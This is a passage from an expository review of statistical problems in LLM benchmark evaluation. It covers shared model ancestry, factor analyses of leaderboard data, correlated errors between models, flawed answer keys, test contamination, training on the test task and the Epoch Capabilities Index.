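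Resampling by family means drawing whole families instead of individual models. With 40 families, each new sample consists of 40 draws, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. The correlation then varies across samples as much as it would if different base models had existed. In the example with 4,000 models, the interval would widen from about ±0.03 to about ±0.16, without anyone having to guess first how similar models in the same family are.

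This needs a fair number of families, and with only five or six the intervals are unreliable. The analyst also has to decide what counts as one family. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, for example, are different base models from the same developer and series. Grouping by series is more cautious but leaves fewer groups.

Resampling also leaves the correlation itself unchanged. A researcher can remove inherited differences by subtracting each family's average from its members' scores and correlating what remains. In the example with two families, this correctly gives a correlation of zero. But like controlling for model size, it discards real differences in ability.

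### Six structures for six benchmarks

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 88 million answers from 4,287 entries on the leaderboard. Besides BBH and IFEval, the benchmarks were GPQA, the hardest problems from MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR, which tests reasoning over several steps with evidence that isn't strictly logical. Hardy and colleagues specified six factor structures in advance and compared how well each fitted. There were too many questions to analyse at once, so they drew a small random set from each benchmark 400 times and combined the results.

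As a control, they also shuffled the benchmark labels in each set of questions, so that a "GPQA" factor might cover some questions about mathematics and some about following instructions, and fitted the structures again. The table gives the CFI with true and shuffled labels. The last column shows how well each structure predicted held-out answers, measured as the chance that it rates a right answer as more likely to be right than a wrong one (0.5 is guessing).

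| Structure | What it assumes | CFI, true labels | CFI, shuffled labels | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent factors | six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| General factor | one ability behind every question | 0.76 | no labels used | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | a general ability that acts through six narrower ones | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | six abilities that may correlate freely | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
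| Bifactor | a general ability plus six unrelated narrower ones | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | the same, but the narrower ones may correlate | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The independent structure fitted very badly, although reporting a separate score for each benchmark, as is usual, assumes something like it. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor model, which fitted better than the four simpler structures and predicted as well as any. The correlated bifactor model fitted best but predicted poorly, which suggests it was partly fitting noise. None of the six reached the usual CFI target of 0.95, but Hardy and colleagues argue that such targets come from much smaller studies and are poorly suited to this one.

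The good fit of a model with a "BBH factor" is by itself weak evidence that BBH measures something distinct, because factors for arbitrary groups of questions also improve the fit. Adding six benchmark factors to the general factor raised the CFI by 0.083. Adding six factors for arbitrary groups, made by shuffling the benchmark labels, raised it by 0.037, almost half as much. In the correlated bifactor model, the arbitrary groups produced nearly nine tenths of the improvement that the true labels did. The true labels still fit better every time, so questions from the same benchmark do have something in common beyond general ability.

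The narrower factors were also hard to measure. On held-out data, the general factor in the bifactor model had a reliability of 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.62 for the MATH factor. The other four factors had reliabilities between 0.25 and 0.29, so a model's score on the BBH or GPQA factor was mostly noise.

Hardy and colleagues warn that the entries are not independent, since many models are built from the same base models. Their later analyses partly allow for this, but their comparison of the six structures, which resampled questions rather than models, does not. The bifactor model beat every simpler structure in every set of questions, but each test counted thousands of related models as separate evidence.

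Shared base models might explain some of the misfit. In all six structures, questions from different benchmarks were more closely related than the structure predicted. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to behaviours that the models share but that are unrelated to the intended abilities. For instance, if a base model had been trained on some of the questions, the models built from it would tend to answer those questions correctly, whichever benchmark they came from.

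### Who submitted the model, and how large it was

In a second analysis, Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in benchmark scores among four sources and their combinations. Differences in benchmark difficulty accounted for 43%, the contributor for 8.6%, the model's architecture and generation for 4.2%, and the type of tuning and deployment for 1.9%. Most of the rest came from combinations of these sources or was unexplained. The four sources ranked in the same order when the researchers used coarser or finer categories.

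The 43% of variance doesn't affect how models rank, because every model is tested on the same hard and easy benchmarks. Of the remaining variance, the contributor accounts for about 15%. "Contributor" means the account that submitted the model, combined with whether the model or its base had since disappeared from Hugging Face. It therefore stands in for many factors that the leaderboard doesn't record, such as training data, budget and skill, and Hardy and colleagues caution against treating it as a causal effect.

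They then examined model size. For raw scores, the average benefit of size was a poor guide to the benefit in any particular setting. They measured this with a slope reliability,

reliability = slope² / (slope² + variance of the slope between settings)

which was 0.53. The standard deviation of the slope was 94% of the average slope, so some combinations of benchmark, contributor and architecture gained about twice the average from extra size, while others gained almost nothing. For the general factor, after controlling for contributor and type of tuning, the reliability was 0.97.

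The two figures are not directly comparable, as Hardy and colleagues say in a footnote. The 0.53 counts differences between benchmarks as instability, and these differences make up 30% of the variation in slopes. A general factor has only one slope, so this source of instability can't affect the 0.97. The 0.97 also depends largely on how much the slope changed when the researchers drew different questions. It is good evidence that the relation between size and the general factor doesn't depend on which questions were drawn, but weaker evidence that the relation would hold in a new family of models.

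The general factor rose by 1.05 units with a tenfold increase in parameters, and the MMLU-Pro factor rose by 0.52. The factors for BBH and GPQA barely changed (−0.05 and 0.07). Hardy and colleagues conclude that knowledge keeps improving with size, while complex reasoning gains little after controlling for general ability.

The condition about general ability matters because larger models do score higher on BBH, but the bifactor model assigns this improvement to the general factor. If BBH, GPQA, MATH and MMLU-Pro all require reasoning, then reasoning is part of what the general factor measures. The BBH factor covers only what BBH questions share with each other and not with questions from the other benchmarks. Larger models could therefore be much better at reasoning even though they show no gain specific to BBH or GPQA.

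Using a chat template, which wraps each question in the format used in instruction tuning, was associated with a 1.82 rise on the IFEval factor and a 1.03 fall on the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may harm flexible reasoning. However, the difference in prompt format could produce both results even if the underlying abilities were unchanged. The MuSR result was also much less stable (reliability 0.47) than the IFEval result (0.99).

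Finally, they ranked the models by general factor instead of average score. The two rankings agreed well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the about 43 models in the original top 1% stayed there, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%.

Hardy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that noise determines the top ranks. But some of the change occurs because the two rankings measure different things. Tuning a model specifically for IFEval and MATH raises its leaderboard average, but the bifactor model attributes much of that gain to the narrower factors. The tuned model can therefore fall in the second ranking even if both of its scores are accurate.

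These controls also account for only part of the models' ancestry, because the analysis of size adjusts for the contributor but not for the base model. Two people who each fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B count as different contributors, although their models started out identical. If the larger base models on the leaderboard also had better training data, the estimated effect of size would include some of that advantage.

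### Inferring a causal order from different base models

Jin and colleagues used the models' ancestry instead of only adjusting for it. They first checked whether scores vary in the same way among the descendants of different base models. Three principal components captured about 97% of the variance across the whole leaderboard. They then computed three components separately for the descendants of each of the eight most common base models.

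The components spanned almost the same space for five of the eight base models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B), with distances between 0.00 and 0.03 on a scale where 0 is identical. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B were 0.23 to 0.36 away from these five. Pooling the whole leaderboard therefore assumes a common structure that some families don't share.

Jin and colleagues used scores on IFEval, GPQA and MuSR to fill in missing scores for descendants of Qwen2.5-14B. The typical error was 12.6 points when they used the whole leaderboard and 7.8 when they used only the models' relatives, a far smaller sample.

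The researchers then tried to infer which capabilities influence which. Among the descendants of one base model, differences in scores must come from what people did to the model afterwards. Jin and colleagues assume that these changes act on three capabilities in a fixed order:

z₁ = s₁

z₂ = a × z₁ + s₂

z₃ = b × z₁ + c × z₂ + s₃

Here z₁ to z₃ are the capabilities, and s₁ to s₃ are independent sources of variation, such as different choices of fine-tuning data. An earlier capability can affect a later one, but not the reverse. The strengths a, b and c may differ between base models, but the weights that turn capabilities into benchmark scores must be the same for all of them.

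Within each group of related models, independent component analysis looks for weighted sums of the scores that vary independently, which should match the three sources. If the assumed order is right, one sum should be the same in every group, because the first capability depends only on its own source. The second sum should also be the same in every group once the first has been removed from it, since only the strength a differs, and similarly for the third. The algorithm tries every way of matching the sums across groups and keeps the one that leaves the sources closest to independent. This method can't find the order from a single base model, because there would be no other group to match.

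The first capability, which Jin and colleagues call general problem solving, mostly combined BBH and MMLU-Pro. The second tracked IFEval and the third was almost identical to MATH, so they infer an order from general problem solving to instruction following to mathematics. The effect of instruction following on mathematics was 0.27 and 0.31 for the two Llama models, and 0.59 and 0.54 for the two Qwen2.5 models.

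### How far the assumptions hold

The order depends on assuming that effects are linear, that the sources are independent and not normally distributed, and that all the base models share one order. Independence is the hardest of these to accept, because a developer who collects good examples of following instructions may also collect good mathematics examples. The two abilities would then improve together without one affecting the other. Jin and colleagues allow for slightly dependent sources and report how far the data depart from independence, but they acknowledge that requiring a causal link between every pair of capabilities is restrictive.

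They also left Qwen2-7B out of the final analysis because the fit was better without it. When they removed fine-tuned models that did worse than their own base model, the general pattern remained but the sources were less independent. When they added two more base models, the first capability changed from general problem solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and more specialised skills. The link from instruction following to mathematics remained.

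The capabilities are also hard to name. The second is a mixture, with a weight of 0.93 on IFEval and 0.77 on MATH. The method can identify a later capability only up to the addition of earlier ones, so the researchers chose the version of each that best matched a single benchmark. For the third capability, MATH gave a perfect match, but so did IFEval, because the mixture and the IFEval score together determine the MATH score. Placing mathematics last in the order therefore needs support from outside this analysis.

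An experiment provides some. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own instructions, with answers written by GPT-4, and tested them again:

| Base model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MATH before | MATH after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 12% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16% | 63% | 13% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33% | 50% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36% | 55% | 29% | 32% |

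Mathematics scores improved a little for the Qwen2.5 models and not at all for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Of those two, only Llama-3-8B was part of the causal analysis. Taken literally, the estimated effect of 0.27 implies that its 38-point gain on IFEval should have raised its MATH score by roughly 10 points. The models trained on IFEval's own instructions, so some of the gain on IFEval may have been specific to those instructions.

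Even for Qwen2.5, higher MATH scores may have an explanation other than better mathematics. The leaderboard gives credit for a MATH answer only if it is correct and in the right format. A model that learns to follow instructions will lose fewer points for badly formatted answers, even if it is no better at mathematics. Jin and colleagues mention this possibility. In that case, instruction following would still have a causal effect, but on the MATH score rather than on mathematical ability.

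The method also gives less plausible orders elsewhere. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, with different benchmarks and mostly different base models, the order was truthfulness, then general reasoning, then mathematics. Among three mathematics exams in MMLU, college mathematics came before elementary and high-school mathematics. If the order showed how skills build on each other, one would expect college mathematics to come last.

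### Recovering ancestry from outputs

All these corrections require knowing which models are related, and developers don't always say. *PhyloLM*, by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), borrows a method from population genetics to work it out from the text that models produce. The researchers cut off lines of mathematics or computer code after 20 to 100 characters and have each model continue them many times. A truncated line plays the part of a gene, and the different continuations are its variants. Two models are similar if they tend to produce the same continuations with the same frequencies:

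similarity = Σ P₁P₂ / √(Σ P₁² × Σ P₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two models' probabilities for a continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all the lines. Suppose there is one line with two possible continuations. If one model chooses them 75% and 25% of the time and another chooses each half the time, their similarity is 0.89. If the two models never produce the same continuation, it is 0.

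The method needs about 4,100 short queries per model to get 32 continuations of each of 128 lines. Yax and colleagues applied it to 111 open and 45 closed models and built a tree from the results. Where the true relationships were known, the tree largely grouped the models into the correct families. For five models descended from Mistral, it reproduced the order of branching exactly.

They also found that a model's similarities to other models predict its benchmark scores. They tested this by leaving out one family at a time, fitting the prediction on the others and applying it to the missing family, so that close relatives couldn't make the task too easy. This is the closest any of these studies comes to resampling by family. The result also suggests that separate families are not fully independent, since data on models in one family helps predict scores in another.

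Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare models by their whole answers. They put 600 questions from six standard datasets to 305 models, convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compress the lists for each model into one short list. Fine-tuning that changes a model's behaviour only slightly should leave this short list nearly unchanged. The tree they built matched known changes in model design and the order in which models appeared, and it revealed relationships that developers had not documented. They criticise PhyloLM for comparing only the first four characters when two models divide text into tokens differently, which may miss differences between their full answers.

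Models can produce similar outputs without sharing an ancestor. Four of the six datasets used in *LLM DNA* (MMLU, HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC) are common benchmarks, and two strong models will often give the same answer because it is correct. Yax and colleagues avoided the benchmarks whose scores they wanted to predict, but skill at mathematics could still affect how a model continues a line of mathematics. Unrelated models can also share many of their mistakes. Correcting for shared ancestry using outputs alone could therefore remove some of the variation in ability that researchers want to study, so documented ancestry is better evidence where it exists.

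### Methods from biology

Biologists had to solve this problem for species. If large body size and slow breeding go together in fifty related species, the common ancestor may have had both. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing the differences between related species instead of the species themselves. The difference between two sister species reflects only changes since they separated. The method takes such differences at every fork in the tree, adjusts them for how long they had to develop, and correlates them. These differences are independent if the tree is right and the traits changed by random steps.

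In the earlier example with 200 models, this would give 199 differences. All but one would be within a family, where the two abilities are unrelated, and the gap between the two base models would count only once. Unlike subtracting family averages, the method keeps that gap as evidence. It can also account for Qwen2.5-7B being closer to Qwen2.5-14B than to Llama-3-8B.

Hardy and colleagues adjust for contributors, and Jin and colleagues analyse each base model's descendants separately, but neither leaderboard study allows for degrees of relatedness between its groups. *PhyloLM* and *LLM DNA* have trees of related models, but use them only to trace models and make predictions about them. Someone could also use them to correct correlations between benchmarks, at least for models with documented ancestors.

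The biological method would need changes first. A merged model has two or more parents, so it doesn't fit on a branching tree. A developer can train one model on another's answers, which passes traits between families, much as bacteria exchange genes. A fine-tuned model may change more in one week of training than its relatives do in several releases, so the time between releases is a poor predictor of how much a model will change.

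## Models that make the same mistakes

Family trees capture only the relationships that developers disclose or that models' outputs reveal. Two models from different companies may have been trained on much of the same web text, or on answers from the same third model. If this leads them to make the same mistakes, a sample with one model per company contains fewer independent observations than models.

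### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two leaderboards: 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 MMLU questions from HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. They left out correct answers because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right.

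The HELM questions have three wrong options, so when two models are both wrong, random choice among those options would make them agree a third of the time. They agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, and agreement there was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected from random choice. Every pair of models was above the random level. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An analysis that treated these two models as independent because they came from different companies would count nearly the same answers twice.

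On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture added 7.6. Pairs of average accuracy with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, so these shared traits explain only a small part of the agreement. Agreement also rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

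But unrelated models can agree more often than random choice would predict. Suppose 75% of the models that err choose one tempting wrong option, and 12.5% choose each of the other two. Two unrelated models will then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of their joint errors, almost exactly the HELM average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for tempting options. Such options may be common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

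*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match. It counts only agreement above that rate as something the pair has in common.

### A measure that adjusts for accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), which also uses how confident each model is:

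CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. Chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and each question has k options, it is

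chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

If two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.6 on ten-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/9 = 0.378. If their observed agreement is 0.50, CAPA is 0.122/0.622, or about 0.20. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, including in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. The rise was steeper for instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. In a small comparison of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the base version of Falcon3 had a CAPA of 0.02 to 0.04 with Mistral and Llama,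 while the instruction-tuned versions had 0.16 to 0.17.

The chance formula treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose both models give the right option a probability of 0.9 on the easy half of the questions and 0.3 on the hard half. The average is still 0.6, but even if the models have nothing else in common, the observed agreement is 0.478 and CAPA is 0.16. Differences in difficulty alone could therefore account for most of the 0.20 in the earlier example.

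Goel and colleagues therefore split the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at each level of difficulty, rising slightly for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder. This suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the overall level of similarity, but it doesn't show that similarity rises with accuracy within each level. It also doesn't rule out that models make the same mistakes because some wrong options are tempting.

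More recent studies also suggest that models from different developers can make correlated errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models on estimation problems correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found more similar errors between a Gemma model and a Qwen model than between two Qwen models of different sizes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models used as judges. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, calculated as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39).

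Some shared error is unavoidable. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), and removing questions whose answers might have leaked made no real difference. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. (The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the questions were unusual.)

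### When the answer key is wrong

Models will also seem to share a mistake when they all give the right answer but the answer key is wrong. Suppose that 3% of the questions in a four-option test have a wrong key, and that the models' real errors are independent and random. Two models that each give the true answer half the time will agree on 34% of the questions where both are marked wrong, which is close to the 33% expected by chance. For two models that give the true answer 90% of the time, the figure is 73%, because most of the questions where both are marked wrong have bad keys.

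Errors in a benchmark's answer key could produce the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, in which better models make more similar mistakes. This explanation is more plausible for HELM, where the trend was steeper and strong models get most MMLU questions right, than for MMLU-Pro. Even good models in Goel and colleagues' study got only about half the MMLU-Pro questions right, so a few errors in the key would make little difference.

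*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same question. When they all fail, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often this happens. Three models that each fail half the questions, with no correlation between any two of them, may all fail together on a quarter of the questions or on none. The first version of the study, in June 2026, reported that all 67 models had failed the same 17 of 330 problems from MATH, or 5.2%, while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3%.

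In September, the project's website, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), published a correction. Sixteen of the 17 failures were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other was a truncated answer. The audit left no MATH, GPQA or competition programming problem that every model had failed. The only remaining case was one of 124 MMLU-Pro questions, and independent raters judged that question ambiguous.

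A few such defects can largely determine the correlation between two models' errors. If two models each miss ten of the 314 properly graded problems, with no misses in common, their errors are very slightly negatively correlated. Adding 16 problems that no answer can pass raises the correlation to 0.58.

Answers to individual questions help separate the explanations for shared mistakes. If a question is merely hard, stronger models get it right more often. If it has a tempting wrong option, weaker models cluster on that option and stronger ones avoid it. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models cluster on one answer that is marked incorrect. If only two of the models share some training data, those two should agree more than the other models' answers to the same questions would predict.

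Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned the pattern for wrong keys into a test. They extended the usual IRT formula with a floor, c, and a ceiling, d:

probability of matching the key = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

They fitted each question twice, once with d = 1, so that very strong models always match the answer key, and once with d = 0, so that these models never do. A question is suspicious if the d = 0 version fits better. Using 114 models and about 21,000 questions, they found that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys.

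That 95% depends on a reference judgement by GPT-5.4, which combined the opinions of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, the test will flag a correct key and the reference judgement will probably confirm the mistake. So the method is good at finding questions that people should check, but it can't by itself distinguish a wrong key from an error that all the best models make.

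### Similar models and correlated benchmarks

In a score matrix with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, shared errors make the rows similar. Convergent and discriminant validity concern correlations between the columns, which similar rows don't imply. For example, if every model misses the same 16 questions on a benchmark, all scores on it fall by the same amount and its correlations with other benchmarks don't change.

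Training data can affect the columns in several ways, though. Suppose two benchmarks, A and B, measure the same ability, which has a standard deviation of 8 points across models. Each score also has a benchmark-specific component with a standard deviation of 6 points. The correlation between A and B is 8² / (8² + 6²) = 0.64. The table shows what happens when training data changes the scores.

| Effect of the training data | Calculation | Correlation |
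| --- | --- | --- |
| Every model gains 10 points on both benchmarks | 64 / (64 + 36) | 0.64 |
| Models become more alike, halving the differences in ability | 16 / (16 + 36) | 0.31 |
| Some models saw more material like A, adding differences of 8 points on A only | 64 / √(164 × 100) | 0.50 |
| A and B share no ability, but some models saw more material like both, adding differences of 8 points | 64 / (64 + 36) | 0.64 |

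When all developers train on the same data, their models' scores vary less, which lowers the correlation between benchmarks A and B. This kind of range restriction could also explain the apparent decline of the general factor in Krakauer's data. Training material that helps some models on A alone also lowers the correlation, but it does so by adding a difference between models that B doesn't measure.

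The last case is the most dangerous for construct validity, because the 0.64 looks the same as a correlation produced by a shared ability. Suppose A and B are both labelled reasoning tests and use questions in the style of school exams, while a knowledge test uses another format. Models that practised on exam questions will do better on A and B but not on the knowledge test. The results will then appear to show both convergent and discriminant validity, even though they come from a method effect that arose in training and not from reasoning ability.

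### Leaked test questions

The best-known way models see benchmark-like material is through test questions leaking into their training data. One leak can raise a model's scores on several benchmarks at once. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model trained partly on six whole benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher across them than a version trained only on clean data. A few such models in a sample would make the six benchmarks correlate more strongly.

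*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) tests for leaks that favour some models over others. Xiao and Cheng compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases, since a model that has memorised a question should do worse when the wording changes. They calibrated the method on 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions. Training on the original test questions raised the accuracy gap between the two versions by 18.7 points on average, while training on the official training questions left it almost unchanged.

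They then applied the method to 47 public models, mostly from the period of Llama-2 and Llama-3, on ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU. The rankings on original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. A deliberately contaminated model fell 17 places on GSM8K. Large unequal leaks therefore seem to have been rare among these models, though the result may not hold for newer ones.

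This comparison would not detect a model that had trained on the paraphrases, so Xiao and Cheng also used newly written questions and found a correlation of 0.972. Neither check can detect a model that has trained on thousands of similar problems, because that training helps with both old and new questions.

Wrong answer keys offer another way to find leaks, because ability doesn't help a model match a wrong key. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) that matched 78% of the keys they flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. That model may have seen the benchmark data or been tuned too closely to the benchmark, and its answers alone can't show which. They also found that errors in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro had been copied into later benchmarks. A model that has learned such an error scores higher on both the original benchmark and the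 later one.

### Training on the test task

Practice on similar problems is legitimate, and most developers now provide it in some form. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied its effects on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They described accuracy by

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log(compute) − c) + θ × N

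where r is the score from guessing, c is the point at which models begin to do better than that, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the advantage of newer models at the same compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and the remaining difference between the two groups was small and not statistically significant. As a check, they trained only some copies of the older models on the task. This recreated the original gap, and training all the models on the task removed it again.

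This extra training may teach the ability rather than just prepare a model for the test. If 600,000 examples teach an older model mathematics, giving all models the same training removes a real difference between them, just as controlling for size can. For MMLU, another experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage was mostly in handling the format. The usual MMLU prompt lists four options for the model to choose from. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of each answer, the newer models had no significant advantage. They also had no advantage on ARC and HellaSwag in their usual form, but gained a large one when the researchers rewrote those questions in the MMLU format. The researchers did not run a similar test on GSM8K, so the newer models may have been better at mathematics.

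Equal training also changed the models' ranking. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places and as many as 21, much more than in the comparison of original and paraphrased questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that training on the test task may be the main reason some model families turn compute into benchmark scores more efficiently than others. If so, the capability components that Ruan and colleagues extracted partly measure how well training had prepared each family for the tests.

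The same confounder affects claims that an ability "emerges" at a certain scale. The older models stayed near chance on MMLU until their training compute reached about 10²² operations, roughly that of Pythia-6.9B. After training on 64,000 task examples, they began to beat chance at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the compute of Pythia-410M. A straight line on log compute then explained 95% of the variance in scores, up from 63%. The larger models' apparent new ability was at least partly an ability to handle the task without practice. Anyone who claims that an ability emerges at some scale should therefore check whether smaller models show it after the same preparation.

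Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the remedy to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model on each benchmark's own training questions before testing it. The average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76 on Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two lists rank the same things. This means that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%.

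So unequal preparation seems to have hidden more agreement between benchmarks than it created, as in the table's third case. But agreement here is averaged over many pairs of benchmarks, and the average would also rise if every benchmark came to reflect general ability more closely. A higher average doesn't show that tests of the same skill now agree more than tests of different skills, which discriminant validity requires.

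Benchmarks often lack suitable training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) replaces them with a single solved example, followed by practice on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. During practice, the model earns a reward when it gives its most common answer across repeated attempts. Before this training, models fine-tuned for reasoning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 27 points higher on average than the base model, but afterwards the gap almost disappeared. To check that the models weren't just overfitting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, and found nearly the same scores on both.

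The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which were trained on a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of training can improve reasoning in a way that task practice doesn't. It may also pass on the stronger model's mistakes, so models trained this way could become more capable but less independent of one another.

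## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its second component

AI models released years apart are hard to compare because they have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once their models score close to 100% on it, and harder ones take its place, so a model from 2023 and one from late 2026 may have no benchmarks in common. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to put such models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, adapts item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions.

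### How the index turns scores into one number

The current formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, has the same form as the one for single questions. C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope (how steeply scores rise with capability):

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose a hypothetical model has a capability of 162 and a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The model is 12 points above the difficulty, and 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. On a harder and steeper benchmark, with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.2, the same model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(0.6)), or 35%.

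In practice, Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. Results from models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose another model scores 77% on the first invented benchmark and 50% on the second. The first score alone implies a capability of 162, and the second implies 165. If the two benchmarks are about equally noisy, the estimate will be closer to 165, because a chance error of 5 percentage points in the score would shift the 165 by about 1 index point but the 162 by almost 3.

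The slopes of real benchmarks differ by at least this much. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have the same difficulty (145.4), but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model's score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month. The other values below come from that issue or from one published three weeks earlier (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

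| Model | Index |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 |

Between the two issues, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which moved scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The new method also gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that the formula is right and that one number can describe each model, so they don't cover the possibility that one model is better at mathematics and the other at software.

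Epoch AI describes the index both as a summary of benchmark results and as a measure of an ability. Its *Overview* calls the index a composite of 41 benchmarks, while its *FAQ* compares it to an IQ test and says it is designed to capture "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". Only the second description implies that the benchmarks should correlate, and the index's formula can't test that description because it assumes a single capability.

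### What the second component contrasts

Epoch AI examined the correlations in November 2025, when the index had 39 benchmarks. The index predicted models' actual scores well, which was one sign of a single dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* then used principal component analysis to look for anything else the benchmarks had in common.

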